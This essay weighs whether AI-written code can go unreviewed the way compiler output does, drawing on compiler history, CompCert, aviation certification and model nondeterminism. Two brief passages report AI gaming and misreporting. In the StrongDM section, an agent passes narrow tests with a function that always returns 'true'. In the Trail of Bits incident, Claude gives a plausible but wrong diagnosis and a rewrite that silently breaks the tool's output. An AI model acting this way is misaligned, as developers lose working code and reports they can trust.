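# When it would be justified to stop reviewing AI-written code, judged by how compilers came to be trusted

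## The comparison between AI code generators and compilers

A compiler translates source code from one programming language into another language, usually the machine code that a processor executes. Most programmers run that machine code every day and almost never read it. As language models write more software, some developers have argued that AI-written code will also go unread, because people will describe what they want in ordinary language, run the result, and ignore the program in between. Others reply that a language model is nothing like a compiler and that someone has to keep reading the code. Which side is right depends on what evidence made it reasonable to stop reading compiler output, and on whether AI-written code can have the same support.

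### What a compiler does

Take a function of three lines in the language C, which returns the number it receives plus one:

```
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The compiler parses the text into a tree (a function with one integer parameter, whose body returns a sum), checks that the types fit together, rewrites the program in an internal form that is easier to simplify, and then chooses processor instructions. For an ordinary 64-bit Intel or AMD machine running Linux, GCC with optimisation on produces two instructions. The first adds 1 to the number and puts the sum in the place used for return values, and the second returns to the caller. With optimisation off, GCC produces a longer sequence that copies the number to memory and back before adding. The programmer doesn't need to care which version GCC produces, because both do what C prescribes.

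A language's *semantics* define exactly what every program in that language does when run. Under C's semantics, `increment(4)` is 5. The C standard does not define what happens when `increment` adds 1 to the largest number an `int` can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 on most machines. Such an operation has *undefined behaviour*, and the compiler may do anything with it.

A *miscompilation* occurs when a compiler silently produces code that behaves differently from what the source program specifies. John Regehr's *gcc-4.2.3 on Hardy/ia32 miscompiles simple code* reports one in the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux. His test program asked whether 1 is greater than 255, with the two numbers stored in slightly different one-byte types. The right answer is 0, for "no", but the compiled program printed 1. Regehr added that all other compilers gave 0, including two older releases of GCC on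 the same system. Their agreement can serve as an *oracle*, an automatic means of telling whether a program's behaviour is right, because anyone can see that one answer differs from the rest without reading machine code.

A *specification* is a statement of what a program must do, precise enough to judge the program against. A sorting program can be specified as "the output contains exactly the items of the input, in ascending order", but "tidy up the list" is too vague. Compilers are unusually easy to specify. CompCert's *Context and motivations*, which introduces a C compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, uses semantic preservation as the specification, meaning that the machine code must behave as the semantics of the source program prescribe. Each source program therefore serves as the specification for its own translation.

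Even a compiler that has been proved correct has parts that must be trusted without proof. According to AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, the proved stages end at an internal form of assembly language, the human-readable notation for machine instructions. CompCert then prints this form as text and passes it to an ordinary assembler and linker to make the executable file. These last steps belong to the *trusted base*, the parts that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not check. AbsInt supplies a separate tool that compares the executable file with the internal form, which reduces the trusted base but does not eliminate it.

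### How an agent's change reaches a reviewer

An *AI code generator* is a language model that writes programs from instructions in ordinary language. It can work alone or as an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools. In February 2026 Apple announced support for agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in Xcode, its program for writing apps. *Xcode 26.3* (2026), Michael Tsai's collection of developers' reactions, describes how these agents work. The agent breaks a request into tasks, looks through the project's files, edits them or creates new ones, builds the project, runs the tests, and takes snapshots of the screen to check the result. Steve Troughton-Smith, a developer of Apple apps, asked an agent to convert the old code of the game SameGame one-to-one from the language Objective-C to Swift. It turned 5,400 lines into 2,900 with no further prompts, though he had to update a few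 project settings.

The compiler is thus a useful tool for the agent itself. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) gave language models access to GCC for programming tasks in C. According to the summary *What happens if you give a compiler to an LLM…*, the share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 percentage points in an experiment with 699 tasks. However, incorrect code can also compile, such as a version of `increment` that subtracts 1.

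In a team, the agent's edits usually arrive as a *pull request*, a proposal to merge a set of changes into the shared code. In *code review*, a person other than the author reads the change before the team accepts it. The reviewer looks for defects, but *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) points out that review also passes on knowledge, brings newcomers into a project, keeps a team aware of what is changing, and serves as a means of governance. *Agentic Programming* (2026), on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, distinguishes agentic programming, in which people care about the code and often review it in detail, from vibe coding, in which they do not look at it at all.

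In a sample of public projects on GitHub, Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, roughly the rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had set the agent to work, against 21.5% for the human-written ones. If that developer counts as the author, those changes had no code review in the sense used here.

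### The argument in premises

Troughton-Smith put the comparison most bluntly, in a thread that the app developer Manton Reece, in *Read the code*, quoted in February 2026. Programmers do not generally audit what their compilers produce, he wrote, and he expected manual review of model-written code to disappear too: "these agents are the new compilers, and prompting them is the new programming". (He had also remarked, on first trying the agent in Xcode, that he would never let it loose on his existing apps.) Spelled out, the argument runs:

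1. Programmers do not read the output of their compilers.
2. They are right not to.
3. What makes them right is evidence of a certain kind, E.
4. E exists, or could exist, for AI-written code.
5. So programmers can stop reading AI-written code.

The wording of the fourth line matters because, if E merely could exist, it follows only that people could stop reading the code once somebody has produced E.

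Premise 1 is true of most programmers, but not all. Some makers of safety-critical software still review the assembly code that their compilers generate. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay by the security company Trail of Bits, adds the example of cryptography. Code that handles secret keys has to take the same time on every input, or an attacker can work out the keys from the timing. Most programming languages have no way to state that requirement, so a compiler can preserve a program's semantics perfectly and still violate it. Until recently, developers avoided this problem by writing such code in assembly by hand. Programmers thus turn to assembly when they need a property that the language's semantics don't cover.

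Few people dispute premise 2 today, although some remember when they would have. *AI Coding Feels Like Using an Unreliable Compiler* recalls a Microsoft C++ compiler that mishandled variable declarations in loops, and the mistrust that such faults caused. The essay argues that current language models resemble those compilers, in that a programmer must inspect the output, test it and often correct it. That argument concerns premises 3 and 4, which are the subject of nearly all the dispute.

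### What made compilers trustworthy

One answer to premise 3 is experience. Anil Dash's essay *Coding agents as the new compilers* (2026) recalls older programmers who at first checked the assembly code to see whether they liked it, but over time learned to trust the system and stopped looking. Regehr's blog post *The Future of Compiler Correctness* likewise holds that the most important testing is use over a development cycle of several years. But the trust he describes is more guarded. He writes that correct compilers "do not exist" and that a project needs a good idea of the situations in which its compiler is wrong.

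The programmer Aaron Eline (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the LLMs-as-compilers Analogy*, starts from the same fact, that all the major compilers have bugs and none comes with a proof of correctness. He says the difference is what happens after a bug report. A compiler's maintainers can reliably trace the fault to a place in its source code and repair it there, and their test suite gives users reasonable assurance that it will not return. Nobody can do this with a language model, because nobody can find and adjust the weights (the learned numbers inside the model) that caused a given mistake. This point is sound for the model but weaker for the program it generates, which is ordinary code that a person or an agent can repair and cover with a new test. The model could still make the same mistake in the next program, and nobody can trace that tendency to its source and repair it there.

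Others focus on predictability. Reece objects to Troughton-Smith that compilers are deterministic and never make decisions about an app's design. In *I still care about the code*, written for Fowler's site, Birgitta Böckeler (2025) argues that language models "are NOT compilers" but "inferrers", because a compiler turns structured input into repeatable output and a model does not. She doubts that more constraints would help, since a model constrained enough to be predictable might lose what made it valuable. The software engineer Avik Das (2025) notes in passing that compilers can also be nondeterministic when they optimise, and that programmers accept this as long as the code's semantics don't change, which partly answers the objection.

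Trail of Bits also mentions determinism, but its argument rests mainly on semantic preservation. A request such as "fix the authentication bug" does not specify which system is meant, what counts as fixed, or which security properties the fix must preserve. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of research that combines language models with compilers, similarly contrasts the equivalence that compilers must guarantee with the subtle bugs that a model's probabilistic output can contain.

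To show that exact input does not solve the problem, the Trail of Bits essay asks three leading models to translate the C function `increment` into Python. All three return the obvious Python version. Python integers grow as large as necessary, so the translated function gives a definite answer for the largest `int`, where C defines none. The essay counts this as a change of meaning that the models missed. By the standard that applies to compilers, though, the translation is faithful, because C allows any behaviour in that case, including returning a larger integer. A programmer who relied on a particular result of the overflow had no guarantee of it in C, and an ordinary C compiler could also have produced a different one. The example is better evidence for the essay's other complaint, that the input may not contain the original developer's intention.

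### Whether AI-written code could have the same support

The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann gives the most direct defence of premise 4 in *Prediction* (2025). He proposes that the model write a mathematical proof that its program meets the specification, and that a small proof checker reject any proof that fails. Programmers would then have no more need to read the code than to read a compiler's machine code. They would still have to trust the checker and the specification, and Kleppmann expects the difficulty to shift to making sure that the specification covers the properties people care about. His conclusion follows if such proofs can be produced. However, the comparison with compilers is looser than he suggests, because programmers stopped reading GCC's output without any proof that it was correct. A proof may be enough to justify leaving AI-written code unread, but it cannot be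 what justified leaving most compilers' output unread.

Some companies have stopped reviewing code without waiting for proofs. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, Justin McCarthy (2026) describes a team at the software company StrongDM whose rule is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Ordinary tests were too weak a substitute for review, because the agent could pass a narrow test by writing a function that always returned "true". The team now relies on scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish and are often stored outside the code. It measures, partly with language models, what fraction of the observed runs would probably satisfy the user. The judging model is therefore part of the trusted base, and McCarthy gives no figures for the faults it missed. Dash also expects code to go uninspected, but on conditions that include written specifications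 and tests by a named, accountable person.

In an incident described in the Trail of Bits essay, running the program and its tests, rather than reading the explanation, exposed a bad AI-written change. Vendetect, the company's tool for detecting copied code, had crashed on a developer's Mac, and Anthropic's model Claude blamed a recursive function and submitted a long rewrite. The engineer who reviewed it found the explanation plausible. The rewrite stopped the crash, but the tool's output was now empty and its unit tests failed. The real cause was a pair of files whose names differed only in capital letters, which the Mac treated as the same file. The essay presents the incident as a warning to review thoroughly, and a person did have to find the real cause.

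In *The Code Nobody Reads*, the programmer Addy Osmani (2026) takes a position between the camps and discloses that he helps build a tool that writes code. He expects line-by-line reading to end for most code in every industry, but only where people have other good grounds for trusting the code. Since nobody can certify a language model the way people certified older code generators, those grounds have to come from the checks around the model. The pace of the change will depend on how hard it is to check work that nobody read and to undo failures that the checks missed. Böckeler similarly weighs the impact of a fault, its probability and the chance of detecting it, and she still wants to read the code where the impact is high and detection is unlikely. On either account, premise 4 can be true of some programs and not others.

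Reading AI-written code may also become less useful. In MIT CSAIL's *Farewell to human readable code* (2026), the computer scientist Nir Shavit predicts that models will stop following human habits of clarity once their training rewards them for optimising code and not just for imitating it, much as chess and Go programs moved away from human styles of play. If he is right, reviewers will need evidence other than their own reading of the code, whether or not the comparison with compilers holds.

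Evidence that compilers can be trusted has come in four main kinds: a record of use, a proof covering the whole compiler, a check on each translation, and random differential testing, which runs several compilers on the same random programs and treats any disagreement as a fault. A record of use or a proof is evidence about the compiler itself, while a check on a translation is evidence about that one output. Differential testing requires several independent implementations of the same specification.

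## Whether nondeterminism is the obstacle

The most common objection to the comparison, which Reece raised, is that compilers are deterministic and language models are not. In *LLMs bring a new nature of abstraction*, Martin Fowler recalls that he could compile a Fortran function a hundred times and get exactly the same bugs, whereas a stored prompt may lead to different behaviour on the next run. He credits Böckeler with the observation that programmers are "moving sideways into non-determinism". But Fowler's bugs came back partly because the compiler was deterministic, giving the same output each time, and partly because it preserved what he had written, including his mistakes, which determinism alone does not guarantee.

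### Four properties behind one word

*Nondeterminism's not the problem*, a May 2026 essay by a programmer who writes as isaacvando, addresses the confusion. In the essay's forum thread, one commenter suggested that people who say "determinism" usually mean that small changes of wording shouldn't change the result. Another thought they mean "semantic determinism", where the compiler's output is right for the source program whatever the compiler does internally. There are four properties in all, counting literal determinism and whether the input has an exact meaning at all.

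| Property | Compiler | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability: the same input gives the same output | Usually | Not by default, but engineers can add it |
| Stability: a small change to the input causes only the matching change in the output | Yes, in what the program does | No |
| Faithfulness: the output does only what the input allows | Yes, apart from bugs | Often, with no guarantee |
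| Exact meaning: the input settles what counts as right | Yes | Only if the input is itself a program or a precise specification |

A compiler keeps a program's behaviour stable. One extra line of source can rearrange a whole function's machine code, but renaming a variable throughout a C program doesn't change what the program does.

Models react to wording in a less orderly way. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on programming problems in their original wording and in altered versions. On 1,055 competition problems, vaguer wording turned 45 of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's failures into passes and 48 of its passes into failures, so its score hardly moved although 93 results changed. For Claude Sonnet 4 the numbers were 52 and 64. In one problem, about the shortest trip through a set of cities, the generated program answered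 14 when the right answer was 11. After the researchers deleted the line that limited the length of a road, the model produced a correct program. On 164 shorter tasks, making only the function names less informative lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by more than seven percentage points. These are older models, and some of Claude's changes may be ordinary variation between runs, because the researchers used it through a commercial service, whereas they ran Qwen on their own machines.

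### Where a model's nondeterminism comes from

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary of K tokens, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / (exp(z_1 / T) + ... + exp(z_K / T))
```

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) shows the effect of a setting called the temperature, T, on a simplified customer-service agent with four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%. The agent usually looks up the customer's order, but one time in five it escalates the case instead, and everything after that differs too. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the leading option rises to 87%, and at zero the software always takes the token with the highest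 score. The random draws come from an algorithm, so they can also be replayed by fixing its starting value (the seed).

In practice, model services give varying answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, September 2025) traces most of this variation to rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects the order in which the numbers for each request are added. Other users' traffic therefore shifts each token's score slightly, which can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

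Horace He had a large Qwen model write about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different texts. The texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". After He replaced the parts of the software that added numbers in an order that depended on the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical.

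The repair was slow at first. In a test with a smaller model, He's version took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 56% fall in a server's throughput when just one of eleven requests needed a repeatable answer, and suggested that this slowdown may be why companies mostly kept the technique for debugging. The slowdown has since shrunk. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports building repeatable calculation into the model with minimal overhead, and *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gets repeatable output at 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token. The output is repeatable only while the model, machine and configuration stay the same, but a new version of GCC can also produce different machine code from the same source.

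An agent's results can vary even when the model's calculations are repeatable. Hydari and Iqbal point out that an agent also reads files, databases and web pages that may have changed since the last run, and that a tool may time out. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent attempted 980 tasks twice at temperature zero, and 113 of them passed once and failed once. Some users can't set the temperature to zero. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Claude Opus 4.7 no longer has the sampling settings.

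Newer models' average results vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) ran its web development tests three times, and the standard deviation of Claude Fable 5's overall grade was 0.004, compared with about 0.025 for two older Claude models. Individual programs can still change between runs when the average is steady, as they did in Akli and colleagues' experiment.

### A repeatable model that is repeatably wrong

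isaacvando's essay predicts that a programmer would run into all the usual problems even with a model that always produced the same program from a given prompt. Xin and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave the model Qwen3-30B-A3B 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load. With the standard settings, the load alone changed the text of 790 answers and the final result of 33. With an existing deterministic mode, the text never changed, but the model was no more accurate. It scored 93.63%, compared with between 93.71% and 94.01% with the standard settings, and gave the same 84 wrong answers every time. Some of those are mistakes in the answer key, but accuracy was still below 97% on a corrected set of problems.

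### A compiler that chooses at random

isaacvando also imagines the reverse, a compiler that picks processor registers at random. Each compilation would give different machine code, and the program would still do what its source prescribes. What makes this acceptable is *refinement*, the relation that holds when everything the output program can do is something the source program allowed:

```
behaviours(output) ⊆ behaviours(source)
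```

If the function `a` prints A and `b` prints B, the C expression `a() + b()` may print either AB or BA, because C does not specify which function runs first. A compiled program that always prints AB refines the source, and so does one that always prints BA. A compiler that chooses between them at random is therefore correct, while one that always leaves out the B is wrong even though it is deterministic. Refinement depends only on the source and the output, so a check on a single translation can also ignore how the translator works. CompCert's correctness theorem uses the same relation for the whole compiler.

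Some compilers have behaved randomly. Click (1996), in *Re: failure due to compiler?*, quotes a report of a BCPL compiler that used random numbers to decide the order in which it generated code. It also had a bug that depended on which procedure came first, so it compiled the same correct program correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Regehr's *Non-deterministic Compilers?* describes a modern version of the problem. Many operating systems place programs at random memory addresses to defend against attackers, so a compiler with a memory bug can produce a working program one time and a broken one the next. Regehr worries that a team could test a correct build of safety-critical software, then recompile it and ship a faulty build.

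Repeatability is useful because real translators have bugs. It lets a programmer reproduce a fault and treat tests of one build as evidence about the next. Click's team at Motorola compiled their compiler with itself and required successive builds to be identical except for the time stamps.

Teams using AI-written code can get most of this benefit more simply by storing the program as well as the prompt. The saved program is fixed text, so what a team learns by testing it stays true however randomly the model produced it. Fowler's worry about stored prompts applies in full only to teams that discard the program and regenerate it each time. Those teams are in the position Regehr describes and need to check every new version.

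### Refinement and the increment function

Nondeterminism played no part in the Trail of Bits example, because all three models translated `increment` into the same Python function. The dispute is only about overflow, in the second row here:

| Input | What C allows | GCC's optimised code | The Python version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2,147,483,647 | anything | −2,147,483,648 | 2,147,483,648 |

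In the second row, GCC's code and the Python version give different results, but both refine the C source. A translation from Python to C would fail, because Python defines the result for that input and a C `int` cannot hold it.

The meaning of the C function can also depend on compiler options that don't appear in its text. GCC's `-fwrapv` option makes overflow wrap around to the smallest number. In a project that uses it, −2,147,483,648 is the only correct answer in the second row, and the Python version is wrong. A model given only the three lines of `increment` can't determine whether the project uses that option. Trail of Bits makes a similar point about a developer who inspected the assembly code and came to rely on what the compiler happened to do.

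### What the prompt leaves open

In *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, Alperen Keles argues that the main difference between prompts and programming languages is that programming in ordinary language is "functionally underspecified by default". Many different programs satisfy the same request, and the model has to choose one. Keles considers this more important than nondeterminism or the model's tendency to make things up. A reader objected that he can trust a compiler's output without checking it because the compiler is deterministic. But a deterministic compiler could produce the same wrong output every time, so he must also be relying on it to preserve the meaning of his program.

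The request "let users reset their password by email" does not settle whether the link expires, whether the page reveals that an address has no account, or whether a reset logs out other devices. These three yes-or-no choices give eight possible programs, and ten would give 1,024. If the request allows whatever it does not forbid, all eight programs refine it, including those whose links never expire. Refinement is a strong guarantee for C because the choices C leaves to the compiler are mostly ones that programmers have agreed not to care about, such as which registers to use. A prompt also leaves open choices that its author does care about but didn't think to mention.

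isaacvando's essay reaches a similar conclusion in fewer words: "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't". The specification of the language Java runs to 892 pages, and if a program departs from it, the Java tools have a bug. A disappointing answer to a vague prompt points to no such bug. Someone could give prompts exact semantics, but the essay notes that writing them would then be much like programming, and that a separate tool would still have to check whether the model had kept to those semantics.

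Vivek Haldar, who defends the comparison with compilers, answers the objection differently in *But LLMs are not deterministic!*. He argues that engineers routinely build reliable systems from unreliable parts, and can do so with language models by writing clear specifications, testing the results and feeding the failures back. He lists caches, threads and garbage collection (the automatic freeing of memory) as unpredictable parts that programmers already accept. This is a good answer to the complaint about randomness. But a garbage collector may run at any moment only because it must follow an exact rule, which is never to free memory that the program can still use. Haldar's method needs something equally exact to test against, so it depends on the specification that Keles finds missing. His checks also include validation by people.

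Some failures occur even when the input is precise. The competition problems that Akli and colleagues used come with constraints, worked examples and exact input formats, and Claude Sonnet 4 still failed almost half of them. Stronger models can make fewer such errors. They can also guess better at what people usually want, but a particular team's users may need something different.

One commenter on Keles's post instructs his agent to ask him whenever a request leaves something unsettled or, if it is working alone, to make a choice and log it for review. He can then check the logged choices separately from the code, but any choice the agent doesn't log will be visible only in the program or its behavior.

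## How programmers stopped reading compiler output, and where they did not

Programmers stopped reading compiler output long before anyone had proved a working compiler correct. Xavier Leroy (2018), in *Trust in compilers, code generators, and software verification tools*, cites a 1967 publication for the idea of proving a compiler correct. By then IBM's Fortran, the first widely used compiler, was ten years old, and its users had learned to rely on it without such a proof.

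### What the first Fortran users doubted

In 1954 nearly all programmers wrote machine code or assembly by hand. John Backus recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that the "automatic programming" systems of the time made a computer five to ten times slower. Programmers had concluded that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. Promoters had added to the scepticism by claiming that these systems had an almost human understanding of the user's needs. When Backus and two colleagues presented their plans for Fortran to IBM's customers in late 1954 and early 1955, the listeners doubted most of all that its programs would be fast. The team thought that customers might well reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones.

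Before the release in April 1957, the main doubt was therefore about speed. Doubts about correctness arose once there was machine code to read. Backus recalls in *Transcript of Presentation*, the record of a 1978 talk, that the compiler's developers were the first to have them. The output often looked so unlike the source that they suspected a mistake, but when they studied the code carefully, they found that it was right. Some jumps matched no statement in the source, and the same loop statement could produce no instructions in one place and many in another.

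George Ryckman, in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, describes the same habit at the General Motors Research Laboratories, where he supervised computer operations. He calls scanning the machine code "great sport" and says programmers would either marvel at the compiler's output or doubt that it made sense. He also mentions many translation errors, but within eight months Fortran accounted for 40% of the work on the laboratories' IBM 704 computer.

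*FORTRAN* (Backus and Heising, 1964) reports that users inspected the machine code, found it acceptable, and slowly came to use the compiler more. This fits the memories Dash reports from older programmers. But the passage is mainly about efficiency, so it is weak evidence that users had checked the code for errors.

Fortran also saved a great deal of money. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, cites the records of a contract programming company, where a debugged instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly. Users found that the programs ran about as fast as hand-written ones. A survey of 26 sites in April 1958 found that more than half of them used Fortran for more than half of their problems. In 1978 a former sceptic asked Backus why people had accepted Fortran so quickly, and he answered that it was mainly economics (*Transcript of Question and Answer Section*).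 The saving explains why people used the compiler but doesn't show that its output was correct. However, the cost per instruction included debugging, so the compiler's own faults had not cancelled the saving.

### Why they could stop looking

Every 704 site ran the same compiler, so IBM could repair it for everyone at once. Hal Stern, who coordinated the work at IBM, received telegrams, letters and phone calls from all over the country and passed each problem to the people who had written the faulty section. He then sent correction cards to every site, including those that had not yet hit the fault. Each site also received a printed listing of the entire compiler, which Backus remembers as four or five inches thick.

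One site's experience with a compiler could help another because the compiler applies the same limited set of rules to every program. Loops in a weather forecasting program and an engine design program go through the same part of the compiler, so each user tests rules that the others depend on.

The faults that survive this process tend to appear only with unusual source code. Leroy gives an example that halves the number 2, negates the result and halves it again, using C's unsigned integers, which wrap around instead of going below zero. The right answer is 2,147,483,647. GCC got it wrong from at least version 3.1.0 to version 4.7.2, whatever the processor or optimisation setting. The bug survived about a decade of use before researchers found it with automatically generated tests.

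Programmers could also find their own mistakes without reading machine code. *Fortran Automatic Coding System* (Backus, 1957) describes a user who took a one-day course and then wrote a program in four hours. The compiler turned his 47 statements into about 1,000 instructions, and the results were wrong. He found the error by studying the printed results, without tracing the program's steps or printing out the computer's memory.

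Programmers could use Fortran without trusting its compiler for everything, because they could work in lower-level code when the compiler didn't suit a task. The compiler could output assembly code for a programmer to alter. From 1958, FORTRAN II let programmers write part of an application in machine code and call it from the rest. FORTRAN III let them mix machine instructions with ordinary statements, though IBM supplied it to only about 20 sites.

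Later compilers had public bug reports in place of Stern's telegrams, so users could learn where a compiler was unreliable even when a bug went unfixed. In GCC's bug 323, which a user reported in 2000, a program computes the same sum twice and gets different results because the processor kept one at a higher precision. The C standard allows extra precision during a calculation but requires rounding when the program stores the result in a variable. Leroy counts dozens of duplicate reports and more than 150 comments. As of 2018 GCC's maintainers had not acknowledged a bug, although in 2009 they had added an option that enforces the rounding. The same behaviour made a number-reading function in the web language PHP run forever on certain inputs, which attackers could use to bring down websites.

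Conformance test suites check a compiler against the published definition of its language. Ada compilers undergo such an assessment, but Rapita Systems' *Coverage vs. Correctness* points out that it does not consider whether the generated code is suitable for safety-related use. Conformance suites also leave much untested, because a compiler may be given any program that someone could write. The testing company Nullstone examined 20 commercial compilers and found integer division defects in 12 of them.

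A programmer who reads only the source can also misjudge a program when the compiler has followed the rules. Leroy describes a case in which Linux kernel code read data through a pointer before checking whether the pointer was null, meaning that it pointed to nothing. Reading through a null pointer is undefined behaviour in C, so GCC assumed that the pointer was valid and deleted the check. Such a read can succeed inside the kernel, and the missing check left a security hole. The deletion was visible only in the machine code, because the source still contained the check.

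### What aviation requires

Makers of aircraft software could not rely on a record of use alone. The standard DO-178C, from 2011, governs the approval of such software and is strictest for Level A, where a failure puts the whole flight at risk. Engineers have to measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and they may do this on the source code. But for Level A, if a compiler or linker generates additional code that can't be traced directly to source statements, paragraph 6.4.4.2b requires someone to verify that this code is correct.

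The standard's own example is a check on the bounds of an array. Suppose an Ada programmer sets one of ten stored readings to zero. The compiler may add a test that the position lies between 1 and 10:

```
-- what the programmer wrote
Readings(I) := 0;

-- what the machine code does, written as source
if I < 1 or I > 10 then
    raise Constraint_Error;
end if;
Readings(I) := 0;
```

A single test covers the source completely because it has no branch, but the machine code has a second path that this test never takes. Steve Morton explains in *Object Code Verification and DO-178C Objective A7-9*, a paper from the testing company LDRA, that engineers needn't force the program down that path, which a good design would make unreachable. They do have to find out that the compiler added the check, then confirm that its limits match the array and that it tests the right variable. The previous version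 of the standard, from 1992, included this requirement but left it out of the summary tables, and some companies resisted it. DO-178C lists it as an explicit objective.

Most teams comply by reading a sample. They write code that contains every kind of construct in their application, compile it, and compare the machine code with the source, often by hand. They should agree on the constructs with the certification authority, and once the software is finished, they must confirm that the sample represented it.

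The results apply only to one version of a compiler with one set of options. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* (2016), for example, covers release 7.4.3 of the company's Ada compiler, running on Windows and generating code for one type of PowerPC processor. Morton notes that people often cite this as a reason not to update a compiler, even when the old version has known problems. The method also assumes that the compiler translates a construct the same way wherever it occurs, and he considers this assumption a risk.

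Teams can instead examine the whole program or measure their tests' coverage on the machine code itself. Software can do some of the comparison between machine code and source. Brauer, Dahlweid and Peleska developed a tool to trace machine code to source for an Airbus control system (*Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software*, 2015). The certification authorities accepted their procedure for Level A.

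### What it cost Airbus and MTU to keep the output readable

Optimisation rearranges machine code and makes it harder to trace, so some companies switched it off. *Towards Optimizing Certified Compilation in Flight Control Software* (Bedin França, Favre-Felix and colleagues) describes how Airbus switched it off for the computers that turn a pilot's inputs into movements of the aircraft. The developers bought their compiler and did not know its inner workings, so they could not certify it and had to check its output. They considered it unacceptable to rely on a tool validated by experience when the software was so critical.

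The team had only a few days to code and verify a million-line program, which was too little time to read all the machine code. Engineers specified the program as a diagram built from a limited set of symbols, such as additions, filters and delays. With optimisation off, the compiler translated each symbol into one of a few fixed patterns. Engineers instead tested those patterns thoroughly, and software then confirmed that the machine code for every symbol in the finished program matched one of them.

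The fixed patterns were slow. To add two numbers, the unoptimised code loaded both from memory, added them and stored the result, which took four instructions. When the numbers were already in the processor's registers, CompCert could often do the same with one. Bedin França and colleagues compiled about 2,500 files in several ways and compared the results with the unoptimised code:

| Compiler and setting | Code size | Estimated worst-case running time |
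|---|---|---|
| CompCert | −25.7% | −12.0% |
| Existing compiler, optimised except for its use of registers | +0.8% | −0.5% |
| Existing compiler, fully optimised | −38.2% | −18.4% |

The existing compiler could produce faster code than CompCert, but Airbus could not use the compiler's optimisations because it had no adequate way to check the result.

MTU, a German engine maker, faced a similar choice under the rules for nuclear power. Its diesel engines drive emergency generators that supply a nuclear plant if the grid fails. *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018), a paper by CompCert's makers and MTU engineers, reports that MTU gave more weight to experience than Airbus did. MTU required a good record among users, tests of the tool itself, and evidence that the tool's makers had followed a structured process.

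MTU's old compiler was "well proven in use", but new bugs still turned up occasionally. The engineers had to evaluate each one, and eventually change their code and code review checklists. Once the supplier stopped supporting that version, MTU could pay the supplier to check whether newly discovered bugs also affected it, or pay to test a newer version. The engineers kept optimisation off to preserve traceability and reduce the risk of faulty code.

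CompCert's proof covers its optimisations, so MTU switched them on. The estimated worst-case processor load fell by about 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack, the memory that holds temporary data. MTU had kept optimisation off in the old compiler as a precaution, so these figures mostly measure the effect of turning it on. They don't show that CompCert optimises better than its competitors.

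Experience still mattered even with the proof. MTU continued to use GCC to prepare the source files and to assemble and link the program, partly because so many people had already used GCC. It also tested the preparation step and checked the finished executable with a separate tool from AbsInt.

### The qualification for the ATR flight computer

In early 2026, CompCert gained official qualification for a new flight computer in the ATR 42 and 72, two regional turboprop airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) calls this the first time a manufacturer of critical avionics software can claim certification credit under DO-178C for using a compiler. A credit allows the manufacturer to drop, reduce or automate tasks that the standard otherwise requires.

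In this case, the compiler counts as evidence that properties of the source code also hold for the machine code, even with optimisation on. If engineers prove that the source code meets its detailed requirements, that proof can replace certain tests of the machine code. Some testing is still required, and the announcement mentions only this one computer. The announcement comes from the company that sells CompCert, but *Building trust* (Sandrine Blazy, 2026), the abstract of a conference talk by one of the compiler's developers, also says that CompCert has qualified for safety-critical avionics.

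Fortran's users moved most of their work to it within about a year and a half, but aviation took almost seventy years to give a compiler this kind of credit. Both decisions could be reasonable, because a wrong calculation at General Motors wasted some computer time and perhaps led to a faulty design that someone would catch later, while a fault in flight control software could bring down an aircraft.

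### Which of these conditions hold for AI code generators

AI code generators have the same kind of economic appeal as Fortran did, and the leading models have far more users than Fortran had in 1958, when it ran on 66 computers. But one user's success with a model is weaker evidence for other users than success with a compiler is. A C compiler translates each new program using rules that millions of earlier programs have tested, while a language model writes new text each time and may produce a correct login page for one customer and a faulty one for the next.

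From experience with a model, a team can therefore estimate its average fault rate, but not which changes contain the faults. If one in 1,000 of the model's changes contains a serious fault that the usual tests miss, a team that accepts 50 changes a week should expect two or three such faults a year. Engineers can often link a compiler fault to the source code that triggers it. MTU's engineers could add a known trigger to their checklists and avoid it, but nobody can draw up a reliable list of the requests that make a model produce faulty code.

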